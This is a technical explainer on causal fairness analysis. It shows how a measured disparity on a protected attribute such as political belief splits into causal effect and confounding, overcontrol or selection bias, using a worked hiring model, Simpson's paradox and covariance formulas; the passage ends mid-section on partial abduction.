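# Splitting a measured disparity on a protected attribute into causal effect, confounding bias, and overcontrol or selection bias

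## The causal vocabulary and the example used throughout

Automated systems score job applicants, borrowers and defendants, and the average scores often differ between groups such as men and women, older and younger people, or conservatives and liberals. Causal fairness analysis is the study of where these differences come from. Usually, part of an observed difference is the effect of the group characteristic on the score, and the rest comes from common causes of both or from the analyst's choices about which variables to hold constant and which people to include.

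Suppose a system that scores job candidates gives conservatives lower scores on average than liberals. Political belief may cause all, some or none of this difference. Family wealth may shape both a person's politics and the training that earns a high score. Belief may also affect scores indirectly, by steering people towards certain employers early in their careers. To separate these possibilities, an auditor needs exact names for the quantities involved and a way to write down what causes what.

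### Disparity, bias and discrimination

A protected attribute, written A, is a characteristic on which law or social norms restrict unequal treatment, such as sex, race, age or political belief. The output, Y, is the score or decision under study. The measured disparity is the difference in average output between groups, given any variables the analyst has controlled for. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, it is the difference between two rates, P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0). Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki (2023) call this statistical disparity in *Dissecting Causal Biases*. When A is continuous, such as degree of conservatism, the measured disparity is the slope of the regression line of Y on A, which equals the covariance of A and Y divided by the variance of A.

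The clause about controls matters a good deal in practice, because a disparity can change when it is measured within each position. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million job applications screened by models from one vendor, pymetrics. Across all positions together, the models recommended 58.3% of White and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold below which US regulators start to suspect adverse impact. When the researchers examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions, which received about a quarter of all Black candidates' applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs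 but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel in the average. The pooled and per-position figures are both correct measured disparities, but neither estimates the causal effect of race.

Binkytė and colleagues use "bias" in its statistical sense, the difference between what a method yields on average and the quantity it is supposed to estimate. They reserve "discrimination" for unjust or prejudicial treatment of people. The bias of a disparity is then the measured disparity minus the causal effect of the attribute. A disparity measured in a fair system can have a large bias, and zero bias does not rule out discrimination, since it means only that the disparity accurately measures the effect.

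*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) uses "bias" and "disparity" differently. It defines a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and a disparity as a direct or indirect causal effect that includes such a bias. Under these definitions, a difference that arises purely from a common cause is neither. The definitions suit a debate about injustice, but they require a moral judgment before anything can be called a bias. The statistical sense of "bias" lets us make that judgment later, so it is better for splitting a measured difference into parts.

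### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and its own background factor. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the framework. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a version with four components: the observed variables, the exogenous variables (written U), the functions that connect them, and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Exogenous variables are unobserved, and their values come from outside the model. A person is, in effect, one draw of all the U's, and the equations then determine everything else about that person.

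The running example adapts a hypothetical hiring case from Binkytė and colleagues, in which socio-economic status influences both a candidate's political belief and their chance of selection. This report adds the previous employer and all the numbers.

| Variable | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Z | Z = U_Z | socio-economic status |
| A | A = Z + U_A | political belief; higher values are more conservative |
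| M | M = 0.5A + U_M | type of previous employer; higher values for employers where conservatives more often work |
| Y | Y = −0.5A + 0.6Z − 0.4M + U_Y | score from the screening system |

The four U's are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Richer candidates tend to be conservative. Money also buys good schools and training, so a richer candidate scores better than a poorer one with the same belief and the same type of previous employer. The system marks candidates down for being conservative and, separately, for having worked for the type of employer that conservatives tend to come from.

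These equations describe causation in one direction only. The equation A = Z + U_A means that status helps to produce belief. Rewriting it as Z = A − U_A is valid algebra but a false causal claim, since changing a person's politics would not make them richer.

The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: Z → A, Z → Y, A → M, A → Y and M → Y. It omits the numbers and shows only which variables depend directly on which others. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that the graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows. A missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow allows one that may be zero. Here there is no arrow from Z to M, so status can affect the type of employer only through belief.

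### Setting a variable as opposed to observing it

Seeing people in raincoats helps predict that the streets are wet, but putting on a raincoat does not make them wet. *Causal Bias Quantification for Continuous Treatments* (Detommaso, Brückner and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to separate prediction from intervention, a distinction written with Pearl's do-operator. The expression E[Y | A=a] is the average score among candidates who happen to have belief a. The expression E[Y | do(A=a)] is the average score if every candidate had belief a, regardless of what would otherwise have determined their belief.

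To compute the second quantity, the analyst replaces the equation for A with A = a and leaves every other equation unchanged. Status then no longer influences belief, but the previous employer and the score depend on belief as before.

The same surgery, applied to one person, gives a counterfactual output: the score this candidate would have received with another value of A. Consider a candidate with Z = 1, A = 1, M = 1 and a score of −0.1. Working backwards through the equations gives the background factors, U_M = 0.5 and U_Y = 0.2. Now set A to 0 and keep those factors. The employer variable becomes 0.5, and the score becomes 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. Status stays at 1, because an intervention on belief changes its consequences and not its causes. The candidate would have scored 0.7 points higher. No dataset contains both scores for the same person, so the second one always rests on the equations.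 (Whether anyone can meaningfully "set" a person's race or sex is a disputed matter that belongs with the question of discrimination.)

Some audits actually carry out a limited intervention. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly? (2026)* reports a correspondence audit of fourteen language models acting as résumé screeners, using matched applications that differ in the signal of race or sex. With over 24,000 paired postings per model, it found that every model from 2024 or later showed either no racial gap or a gap of up to 3.01 percentage points in favour of Black applicants, whereas the earlier bias had favoured White applicants. Since the auditors control the signal, wealth and schooling cannot explain such gaps. But the audit addresses a narrower question, because changing the signal on an otherwise identical résumé leaves out any earlier effects of race on the applicant's education and career. The raw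 group differences in the pymetrics data include all of those effects.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A third variable can be related to the attribute and the output in three basic ways. A confounder is a common cause of both. A mediator is an effect of the attribute and a cause of the output. A collider is an effect of two other variables, in the simplest case the attribute and the output.

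| Role | Graph | Path between A and Y | After conditioning on the middle variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder Z | A ← Z → Y | open, not causal | closed |
| Mediator M | A → M → Y | open, causal | closed |
| Collider S | A → S ← Y | closed | open, not causal |

A path carries statistical association when it is open and none when it is closed (or blocked). Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases that share its value, and it switches the variable from open to closed or vice versa. Traag and Waltman note that many routine steps amount to conditioning, such as adding a control to a regression, analysing subgroups separately, normalising a score by field, or admitting only certain people to the sample. One closed variable closes the whole path, and two variables are associated if at least one path between them is open.

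The hiring example shows why conditioning on a confounder closes the path through it. Rich candidates are more conservative and also better trained, so belief helps predict training. Among candidates of equal status, belief no longer predicts training, so any remaining association between belief and score must come from elsewhere.

Adjusting for a mediator involves the same arithmetic, but the association it removes is part of the effect. Plečko and Bareinboim present graduate admissions at Berkeley as a toy model with two kinds of department. Women choose a science department with probability 0.5 and men with probability 0.7. The probability of admission is 0.1 in the arts and 0.8 in the sciences, and gender has no direct influence on the decision. Men's admission rate is still 14 percentage points higher (0.2 × 0.7), which matches the gap in the real data. The gap vanishes among applicants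 to the same kind of department, because the only path from gender to admission runs through the choice of department. Specialists sometimes confuse the roles even in this example. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) describes the Berkeley pattern as confounding in one passage and as mediation in another. Only the second description is correct, because gender precedes the choice of department, and the first would treat a causal effect as a bias.

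Colliders are less intuitive. In a variant of the hiring case, Binkytė and colleagues suppose that the data come mainly from labour union records. Liberals join unions more often, and so do people who get the job. In an extreme version, half of all candidates get the job regardless of politics, and the records contain exactly the candidates who are liberal or got the job. Every conservative in the records then got the job, but only half of the liberals did. Political belief and hiring are unrelated among all candidates but strongly associated in the records, because conservatives enter the records only by getting the job. Epidemiologists have known a version of this for decades as Berkson's bias. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes how a sample of hospital patients can show a negative association between risk factors that are unrelated in the general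 population.

Conditioning on a consequence of a collider also opens the path, but only partly. The same variable can be a mediator on one path and a collider on another, and conditioning on it then closes the first path and opens the second. Detommaso and colleagues name a bias for each role: confounding bias for a hidden confounder, overcontrol bias for conditioning on a mediator, and selection bias for conditioning on a collider.

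A variable's role is a claim about the world that can rarely be established from the data alone, since several graphs can fit the same observations. For COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending, Plečko and Bareinboim treat age and gender as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and degree of charge as mediators. Their diagram allows age and race to share unobserved causes, which is enough to open a non-causal path even though age does not cause race. An analyst who treated prior offences as a confounder instead would get a different answer from the same records.

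### Direct, indirect and total effect

The total effect is the change in output from setting A to a new value, along all causal paths. The direct effect is the change from setting A to the new value while every mediator keeps the value it would have under the old A. The indirect effect is the change when A keeps its old value in the output's equation but the mediators take the values they would have under the new A.

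In the running example, the direct effect of a one-unit rise in conservatism is the coefficient of A in the equation for Y, −0.5. The same rise increases the employer variable by 0.5, and each unit of that variable lowers the score by 0.4 points, so the indirect effect is 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2. The total effect is −0.7, which is the same size as the change in the single candidate's counterfactual score but has the opposite sign.

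The two parts add up neatly because the equations are linear. For their paper on discrimination law, Binkyte and colleagues simulated a hiring process with a logistic equation. Liberals got the job less often than conservatives, 28.9% against 37.3%, but the total effect of being liberal was positive, at +0.027. The direct effect was −0.117, and the indirect effects were +0.135 through community service and +0.027 through place of residence. These sum to +0.045 rather than +0.027, which can happen when the equations are not linear. More importantly, the raw difference of −0.084 has the opposite sign from the total effect.

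The size of a direct effect also depends on which mediators the graph includes. Suppose that conservatism lowers the score partly through the wording of the application letter. Adding the letter to the model as a second mediator would shift some of the −0.5 direct effect into the indirect effect. The total effect would stay at −0.7, because describing a causal path in more detail does not change the effect along it. Traag and Waltman observe that this holds for total effects in general.

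The "total effect" of a sensitive attribute on a model's output is properly only the difference that a change in the attribute would cause. People who use the term loosely usually mean the whole observed difference in output, which this report calls the measured disparity. Plečko and Bareinboim call that difference "total variation", a similar name that adds to the confusion. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions (2020)* notes that the total causal effect equals the raw difference when there is no confounding. This also requires that nobody has conditioned on a consequence of the attribute. The loose usage is harmless when the two quantities are equal, but in general they are not.

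In the running example, the covariance of A and Y is −0.8 and the variance of A is 2, so the raw slope of the score on belief is −0.4. Moving a candidate one unit towards conservatism would lower the score by 0.7, but a candidate who is one unit more conservative than another scores only 0.4 lower on average. A larger sample would not close this gap, because the estimated slope would converge to −0.4. An auditor who took that slope for the effect of belief would understate that effect by three sevenths.

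## The measured disparity as causal effect plus bias

In the hiring example, the raw slope is −0.4 and the total effect is −0.7, so the bias is +0.3. This bias is the difference that would remain between the groups if everyone had the same value of the attribute.

### Two groups

Let A = 1 stand for conservatives and A = 0 for liberals. Write Y_1 for the output a candidate would get with A set to 1, and Y_0 for the output with A set to 0. A conservative's actual output is Y_1 and a liberal's is Y_0, so the measured disparity is

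E[Y_1 | A=1] − E[Y_0 | A=0].

This expression compares different people under different values of the attribute. To pull the two differences apart, subtract and add E[Y_0 | A=1], the average output that conservatives would get if they were liberals:

measured disparity = (E[Y_1 | A=1] − E[Y_0 | A=1]) + (E[Y_0 | A=1] − E[Y_0 | A=0]).

The left bracket compares conservatives with themselves under two values of the attribute, which gives the average effect of being conservative on conservatives. The right bracket compares conservatives with liberals when everyone has A = 0. Any difference there is the bias, because it must come from other ways the two groups differ.

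Economists use the same identity to explain why naive comparisons mislead. *The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, asks whether hospitals make people healthier. In a 2005 US health survey, 7,774 people who had spent a night in hospital in the past year rated their health about 0.7 points worse, on a five-point scale, than 90,049 people who had not. But people who go to hospital are probably less healthy to begin with, and would report worse health even without the stay. This bias could be large enough to hide a real benefit. The chapter calls the whole right-hand bracket "selection bias", because sick people select themselves into hospital. Here it counts as confounding, because earlier illness causes both the hospital stay and the poor health afterwards.

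The bias can be larger than the effect and have the opposite sign. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a candidate is rich (Z = 1) or poor (Z = 0). Rich candidates are conservative (A = 1) with probability 0.8 and poor candidates with probability 0.2. The system selects a candidate with probability 0.3 + 0.4Z − 0.1A. Among 1,000 candidates, the expected numbers are as follows.

| | Conservatives | Selection rate | Liberals | Selection rate |
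|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 400 | 60% | 100 | 70% |
| Poor | 100 | 20% | 400 | 30% |
| All | 500 | 52% | 500 | 38% |

Being conservative lowers every candidate's chance of selection by 10 percentage points, whether they are rich or poor. Yet the overall selection rate is 14 points higher for conservatives, because most of them are rich.

If the 500 conservatives were liberals with the same wealth, the system would select 70% of the 400 rich ones and 30% of the 100 poor ones, or 310 people (62%). The effect on conservatives is therefore 0.52 − 0.62 = −0.10. The bias is 0.62 − 0.38 = +0.24, and the two add up to the measured disparity of +0.14.

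This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses in the combined data. Binkytė and colleagues cite it as an extreme case of what can go wrong when an auditor measures discrimination without considering causal structure. An auditor who saw only the rates of 52% and 38% might conclude that the system favours conservatives and recommend correcting it in favour of liberals, which would increase the penalty conservatives already face.

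The two overall selection rates do not determine how the disparity splits into effect and bias. A second system that ignored wealth and selected 52% of conservatives and 38% of liberals at random would produce the same measured disparity, but the effect would be +0.14 and the bias zero. A disparity can also consist entirely of bias. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) mentions a possible example, the "obesity paradox": patients with more body fat are more likely to survive intensive care, although evidence suggests that the fat is not what helps them.

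The identity itself needs no assumption about the causal graph, because it only adds and subtracts the same number. The assumptions come in when someone has to supply that number. The figure of 62% came from knowing the system's equation and what determines wealth and belief. (Whether data can stand in for the equations depends on the graph and on what the auditor has recorded.)

### The choice of reference group

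The split above takes conservatives as its reference group: it reports the effect on them, and it measures the bias as if everyone were liberal. Adding and subtracting E[Y_1 | A=0] instead, the average output liberals would get as conservatives, gives an equally valid split:

measured disparity = (E[Y_1 | A=0] − E[Y_0 | A=0]) + (E[Y_1 | A=1] − E[Y_1 | A=0]).

Now the effect is the effect on liberals, and the bias is the difference that would remain if everyone were conservative. Plečko and Bareinboim base one of their decompositions on this form, with the A = 0 group as the baseline, and then divide the effect into direct and indirect parts.

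They also give a version for the whole population, which uses the total effect as defined earlier, E[Y | do(A=1)] − E[Y | do(A=0)]. It needs one more quantity. The experimental spurious effect at a value a is the average output among people who have that value minus the average output if everyone had it. In the COMPAS data, for example, this would be the average predicted risk of reoffending among White defendants, minus the average prediction if all defendants were White. The population version is then

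total variation = total effect + (spurious effect at A=1 − spurious effect at A=0).

"Total variation" is their name for the measured disparity without controls. Writing out the two spurious effects confirms the formula, because the averages under do(A=1) and do(A=0) cancel against the total effect and leave only the difference between the observed averages.

In the coin example, the system would select 40% of candidates if everyone were conservative and 50% if everyone were liberal, so the total effect is −0.10. It selects 52% of actual conservatives, so the spurious effect at A = 1 is 0.52 − 0.40 = +0.12. It selects 38% of actual liberals, so their spurious effect is 0.38 − 0.50 = −0.12. The disparity is the total effect plus the spurious effect for conservatives minus the spurious effect for liberals, or −0.10 + 0.12 − (−0.12) = +0.14.

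(Anyone who compares the two papers should watch the signs. *Causal Fairness Analysis* defines the spurious effect the other way round, as the interventional average minus the observed one, and so subtracts the term for A = 1 from the term for A = 0. The 2023 paper uses the signs given here. The results agree.)

The bias of 0.24 splits into two equal parts because each spurious effect compares one group with the whole population, and each group is half of the population. In general, the population bias is a weighted average of the two biases from the group versions. The bias with everyone liberal is weighted by the share of conservatives, and the bias with everyone conservative is weighted by the share of liberals. The total effect is likewise the average of the effects on the two groups, weighted by their size.

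The three versions give identical answers when belief has the same effect on every candidate, as in the coin example, but differ when the effect varies. If the selection probability is changed to 0.3 + 0.4Z − 0.2AZ, the system penalises conservatism by 20 percentage points among the rich and not at all among the poor. The measured disparity is then 0.46 − 0.38 = +0.08.

| Reference group | Effect | Bias | Sum |
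|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −0.16 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| Liberals | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.08 |
| Whole population | −0.10 | +0.18 | +0.08 |

The effect on conservatives is four times the effect on liberals, because 80% of conservatives are rich but only 20% of liberals are. All three rows are correct, and the right choice depends on what the auditor wants to know. If conservative candidates complain about their treatment, the effect on conservatives is the relevant one. The population effect is more useful for describing the whole system, including how it would treat people whose beliefs changed.

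Some analysts combine the population effect with the simpler bias term from the first version, and they then need a third term for the parts to add up to the disparity. *Unconfoundedness*, a textbook chapter on causal inference, splits a simple difference in mean outcomes into these three parts. In the modified coin example, they are the population effect of −0.10, the difference of +0.24 that would remain if everyone were liberal, and a correction of −0.06 for unequal effects. The correction equals the share of liberals times the gap between the effect on conservatives and the effect on liberals, or 0.5 × (−0.16 + 0.04).

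The choice of reference group can determine whether an audit finds any effect. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a startup whose hiring depends on gender, age and education. Among younger applicants, men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to get the job, and among older applicants women have the same advantage over men. Half of the applicants are young, so the average effect of gender in the whole population is zero. But female applicants tend to be younger, and Plečko and Bareinboim calculate that women as a group would be 3.6 percentage points more likely to get the job if they were men.

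In this model men and women also have equal hiring rates overall. With the whole population as reference, the disparity, the effect and the bias are all zero. With women as reference, the effect is +3.6 points and the bias is −3.6 points, so they sum to the same zero disparity. Neither a comparison of hiring rates nor the split based on the whole population would reveal that the company treats most of its female applicants worse for being women.

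### The same people or the same attribute

Treating each person as one draw of the exogenous variables gives a more general way to write the split. Plečko and Bareinboim express each quantity as a sum over the possible background profiles u. Let y_a(u) be the output for a person with profile u when A is set to a. Then, with the signs used above:

- total effect = Σ [y_1(u) − y_0(u)] P(u)
- spurious effect at a = Σ y_a(u) [P(u | A=a) − P(u)]

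In the total effect, each person's output changes with the attribute while the weights on the profiles stay the same. In the spurious effect, only the weights change, because people with A = a have a different mix of backgrounds from the population as a whole. Spurious differences arise whenever we compare different units of the population, an idea that Plecko and Bareinboim (2023) trace to Pearson in the 19th century.

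Only two profiles matter in the coin example, rich and poor, and each has a population weight of 0.5. Among conservatives, the weights are 0.8 for the rich and 0.2 for the poor. With everyone's belief set to conservative, 60% of the rich and 20% of the poor are selected. The spurious effect at A = 1 is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.5) + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.5) = +0.12, as before.

### Continuous attributes

Belief is a matter of degree in the running example, and age is continuous in real data. With such attributes there are no two groups to compare, so the measured disparity is a slope. Detommaso and colleagues derive the corresponding split in Proposition 2.7 of their paper on continuous treatments. The paper covers treatments in general, not protected attributes specifically, so treating belief or age as the treatment is an interpretation. The algebra is the same, but someone still has to say what it means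 to change a person's age or belief slightly while keeping their background the same. Plečko and Bareinboim remark that nobody intends to set a protected attribute literally, but that the effect still has a definite meaning once a structural causal model is given.

The derivation starts from the average output among people with A = a. Write u for all the background factors except the attribute's own, U_A, which no longer matters for the output once the value of A is fixed. Let p(u | a) be the density of these factors among people with A = a. The average is each background's output, weighted by how common that background is:

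E[Y | A=a] = ∫ y_a(u) p(u | a) du.

The value a appears in two places, in the output and in the density. Differentiating with respect to a therefore calls for the product rule:

d/da E[Y | A=a] = ∫ (∂y_a(u)/∂a) p(u | a) du + ∫ y_a(u) (∂p(u | a)/∂a) du.

The integral with ∂y_a(u)/∂a is the causal effect, averaged over people with A = a. It measures how the output responds to the attribute when people's background factors stay fixed, and it includes indirect effects because the mediators in y_a(u) can respond to the attribute. The integral with ∂p(u | a)/∂a is the bias. It measures how the average output changes as the mix of backgrounds shifts with A, with the output for each background held fixed.

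In the running example, substituting the equation for M into the equation for Y gives

y_a(u) = −0.7a + 0.6U_Z − 0.4U_M + U_Y.

With the background factors held fixed, each additional unit of conservatism lowers the score by 0.7, which is the total effect. The bias depends on how the factors vary with belief. U_M and U_Y are independent of belief, so they add no bias. But among candidates with belief a, socio-economic status has mean a/2 and variance 1/2, so one more unit of conservatism goes with half a unit more status on average. Each unit of status raises the score by 0.6, so the bias is 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.3, and the measured slope is −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4.

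If the auditor controls for some variables c, the density becomes p(u | a, c) and the derivation is otherwise the same. The causal part is the average total effect among people with those values of a and c. The bias depends on how the mix of backgrounds shifts with A among people who share c. Controlling for status removes the bias in the running example because the mix of relevant backgrounds no longer shifts with belief.

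The formula assumes that the outputs and the density change smoothly with a. Scores often do, but a yes-or-no decision jumps from 0 to 1 at a cutoff, and its derivative for a single person is zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is to average over U_Y first and use the probability of selection, which can change smoothly.

### The bias as a covariance

Theorem 2.9 in the same paper puts the bias in the form of a covariance. The derivative of a density equals the density times the derivative of its logarithm. Let

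s(u, a) = ∂ log p(u | a)/∂a,

which is the proportional rate at which background u becomes more common as a rises. It is positive for backgrounds that become more common and negative for those that become rarer. The bias is then the average of Y × s among people with A = a. Since the density always integrates to one, gains for some backgrounds must balance losses for others, and s averages to zero. The average of a product is a covariance when one of the factors has mean zero, so

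bias = Cov(Y, s | A=a).

The bias is positive when the backgrounds that become more common with A receive high outputs, and negative when they receive low outputs. Even a large shift in backgrounds causes no bias if it is unrelated to the output.

In the running example, status Z is normally distributed among candidates with belief a, with mean a/2 and variance 1/2. Differentiating the log density gives s = Z − a/2, the difference between a candidate's status and the average status of candidates with the same belief. Among candidates with a = 1, the average status is 0.5, so a candidate with Z = 1 has s = 0.5. The covariance of the score with s is 0.6 times the variance of status among candidates with the same belief, which is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The other background factors do not contribute to this covariance because they are independent of status.

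### From two groups to a slope

The formula for slopes is the two-group identity applied to groups that lie very close together. Take candidates with belief a + h and candidates with belief a, and divide the difference in their average scores by h:

(E[Y | A=a+h] − E[Y | A=a]) / h = E[Y_{a+h} − Y_a | A=a+h] / h + (E[Y_a | A=a+h] − E[Y_a | A=a]) / h.

As h shrinks to zero, the left side becomes the slope of the average score. The term with Y_{a+h} − Y_a becomes the average response of people with belief a. The remaining term is the difference between the averages of the same outputs, those with A set to a, over two slightly different mixes of people, so it becomes the integral with ∂p(u | a)/∂a.

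The equations in the running example are linear, so the disparity splits into effect and bias in the same proportions however far apart the two belief values are. Candidates with belief 1 score −0.4 on average, and candidates with belief 0 score 0. If the candidates with belief 1 had belief 0 instead, they would average +0.3, because their average status is 0.5. The disparity of −0.4 is therefore an effect of −0.7 plus a bias of +0.3. For candidates with beliefs 0.1 and 0, the disparity is −0.04, the effect is −0.07 and the bias is +0.03.

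In the limit, it no longer matters which of the two groups is the reference, since people with belief a + h and people with belief a become the same people. But the slope formula still gives the effect on people at one value of the attribute, which may differ from the effect on people at other values. Suppose that the system penalises conservatism less in richer candidates, and add 0.2AZ to the equation for the score. The effect on a candidate with status Z is now −0.7 + 0.2Z. More conservative candidates are richer on average, so the effect on them is weaker. The bias grows with conservatism, because status raises the scores of more conservative candidates by a larger amount.

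| Belief a | Average effect at a | Bias at a | Slope of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| 0 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

A linear regression on all the candidates still has a slope of −0.4, and the average effect in the population is still −0.7. Near a = 2, however, the measured disparity disappears. An auditor who compared only fairly conservative candidates with slightly more conservative ones would find no difference in their scores, although each additional unit of conservatism lowers these candidates' scores by half a point on average.

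## The part due to confounding

In the running example, socio-economic status is the only source of bias. Suppose the system ignores both belief and previous employer, so the score is Y = 0.6Z + U_Y. Changing a candidate's politics would then have no effect on the score. But higher status still makes people more conservative, so a conservative candidate is probably richer than a liberal one, and richer candidates score higher. The average score therefore rises by 0.3 with each unit of conservatism, and all of this disparity is bias.

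*A roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases* (2025) traces confounding bias to an open back-door path, a path from the attribute to the output that starts with an arrow into the attribute, such as A ← Z → Y. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) gives an example from education. If rates of ADHD diagnosis vary with socio-economic status, and socio-economic status also affects results in science and mathematics, then students with and without a diagnosis would get different results even if schools treated them identically.

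Confounding arises in comparisons between groups, not when only belief changes, because a candidate's own status then stays the same. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) therefore omits a confounding term when it divides the harm a treatment does to individuals.

### The linear formula

Let status affect belief with coefficient α and the score with coefficient γ:

- A = αZ + U_A
- Y = τA + γZ + U

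Here τ is the total effect of belief, including its effect through the previous employer, and U represents the remaining background factors. Z and U_A are independent, each with variance 1, and U is independent of both.

The variance of A is 1 + α², and its covariance with Z is α. One more unit of conservatism therefore goes with α/(1 + α²) more units of status on average. Each unit of status adds γ to the score, so

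measured slope = τ + γα/(1 + α²).

Detommaso and colleagues give this result for a model with one hidden confounder. With α = 1 and γ = 0.6, the bias is 0.6/2 = +0.3, which turns the effect of −0.7 into a slope of −0.4. Binkytė and colleagues show that, for any variances, the bias is αγ times the variance of Z divided by the variance of A.

The bias is zero if either coefficient is zero, so a variable that affects only belief or only the score does not confound the comparison. The bias is positive if the coefficients have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs.

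Doubling γ doubles the bias, but raising α increases it only up to a point. With γ = 0.6, the bias is 0.24 at α = 0.5, peaks at 0.3 at α = 1, and falls to 0.18 at α = 3. A large α spreads candidates over a wider range of belief, so one unit of belief corresponds to a smaller difference in status. The decline is partly a matter of units, since the bias per standard deviation of belief keeps growing with α, from 0.42 at α = 1 to 0.57 at α = 3.

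(When they discuss their formula, Binkytė and colleagues swap the two coefficients. They describe the bias as linear in the effect of status on belief, and conclude that this effect matters more than the effect of status on hiring, especially when both are strong. The formula implies the reverse. When both coefficients are 1, a small change in α leaves the bias almost unchanged, while a change in γ moves it by half as much.)

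They also write the bias in terms of covariances, which an auditor can estimate if status is on record:

bias = [Cov(Z,A) Cov(Y,Z) − b Cov(Z,A)²] / [Var(A) Var(Z) − Cov(Z,A)²],

where b is the measured slope of the score on belief. In the running example, Cov(Z,A) = 1, Cov(Y,Z) = −0.1, b = −0.4, Var(A) = 2 and Var(Z) = 1. The formula gives (−0.1 + 0.4)/(2 − 1) = +0.3, as it should.

Status raises the score, but it also makes candidates more conservative, and the system penalises conservatism. The two influences nearly cancel, leaving a covariance of −0.1 between status and score, so rich and poor candidates get similar scores on average. An auditor who dropped status from the analysis because it barely correlates with the score would miss the entire bias.

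### More than one confounder

The biases from several confounders can add up. Suppose that older candidates are more conservative and score higher because of their experience. Let W be age, with variance 1 and independent of status, so that belief becomes A = Z + W + U_A and the score gains a term 0.6W. Belief now has variance 3, so status and age each contribute 0.6/3 = +0.2, for a total bias of +0.4. Binkytė and colleagues prove a similar additive result for two independent confounders when all variables have variance 1.

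The contributions can also cancel. If older candidates scored lower instead, through a term −0.6W, status would contribute +0.2 and age −0.2, and the bias would be zero. An auditor who then controlled for status alone would create a bias of −0.3. Plecko and Bareinboim mention that researchers can test for confounding by checking whether the average among people with A = a equals the average under do(A=a). Here the two averages would be equal, so the test would miss both strong confounders.

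### The formula for two groups

When belief, wealth and selection are all yes-or-no variables, the bias depends on two things: how much richer one group is than the other, and how much wealth helps within each group. Let g₀ be the gap in selection rates between rich and poor liberals, and g₁ the gap between rich and poor conservatives. For groups of equal size, the closed form from Binkytė and colleagues amounts to

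bias = [P(Z=1) − P(Z=1 | A=0)] × (g₀ + g₁).

In the coin example, half of all candidates are rich but only 20% of liberals are, and wealth raises the selection rate by 40 percentage points in both groups. The bias is (0.5 − 0.2) × (0.4 + 0.4) = +0.24, which matches the earlier calculation.

Their formula for groups of any size is longer, but it simplifies. If p is the share of conservatives, then

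bias = [P(Z=1 | A=1) − P(Z=1 | A=0)] × [p g₀ + (1 − p) g₁].

The first bracket is the difference in the share of rich people, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the example. The second is a weighted average of the two wealth gaps and equals 0.4. In the modified example, where wealth helps conservatives by only 20 points, the average gap is 0.3 and the bias is 0.18.

According to Binkytė and colleagues, the bias vanishes when belief and wealth are independent, when wealth has no direct influence on selection, or when its influence is equal and opposite in two groups of equal size. In the last case, the system might favour rich conservatives over poor ones exactly as much as it favours poor liberals over rich ones.

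This third case depends on taking the whole population as the reference. Suppose wealth adds 40 points to a conservative's chance of selection and subtracts 40 points from a liberal's. The population bias is zero. But if everyone were liberal, the actual conservatives, who are mostly rich, would do 24 points worse than the actual liberals, and if everyone were conservative, they would do 24 points better.

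The largest possible bias is 1 or −1. It occurs when all conservatives are rich, all liberals are poor, and wealth alone decides selection. The disparity is then 100 percentage points and the effect of belief is zero. (Binkytė and colleagues place the maximum in a population where everyone has the same belief and the same status, but such a population has no second group to compare with. Their formula for equal groups also rules it out, since its first factor cannot exceed one half.)

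### Measurements on benchmark data

Binkytė and colleagues measured confounding in four datasets that fairness researchers often use: COMPAS, Boston Housing, Communities and Crime, and the Dutch census. In each, they compared the disparity before and after controlling for the confounders identified from a causal graph. No single confounder produced significant bias, but together they produced more, enough in the Dutch data to cancel out the disparity.

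The two findings are compatible, because many small contributions with the same sign can add up to a large one. An auditor who checks candidate confounders one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that confounding is small. However, the estimates depend on the accuracy of the causal graphs. Algorithms inferred these graphs from data, and the researchers concede that such algorithms have trouble producing reliable ones.

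A simulation avoids this problem because its author knows the true graph. Detommaso and colleagues simulated patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol, with heart disease as the outcome. Age, earlier cholesterol, frailty and diabetes affected both the dose and the risk of disease. The estimated bias clustered around zero when all four were controlled for and was very pronounced when none were.

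### Dividing the bias among background factors

An auditor cannot tell from a single figure for confounding which common causes matter. In linear models with independent confounders, the formulas above give each confounder's share. Plecko and Bareinboim's method works for models of any form, including those in which one confounder influences another. The spurious effect is the gap between the average outcome among people with A = a and the average outcome under do(A=a). Their method divides this effect among the exogenous variables behind the confounders.

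The method builds on abduction, which means working backwards from evidence to the likely values of the background factors. Learning that a candidate is conservative, for example, makes it more likely that the candidate is rich. In partial abduction, the evidence updates only some of the factors. The others are "frozen": they keep the distribution they have in the whole population. If F is the set of frozen factors, the average output becomes

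E[Y | A=a, F frozen] = Σ P(f) E[Y | A=a, F=f],

with the sum running over all possible values f.

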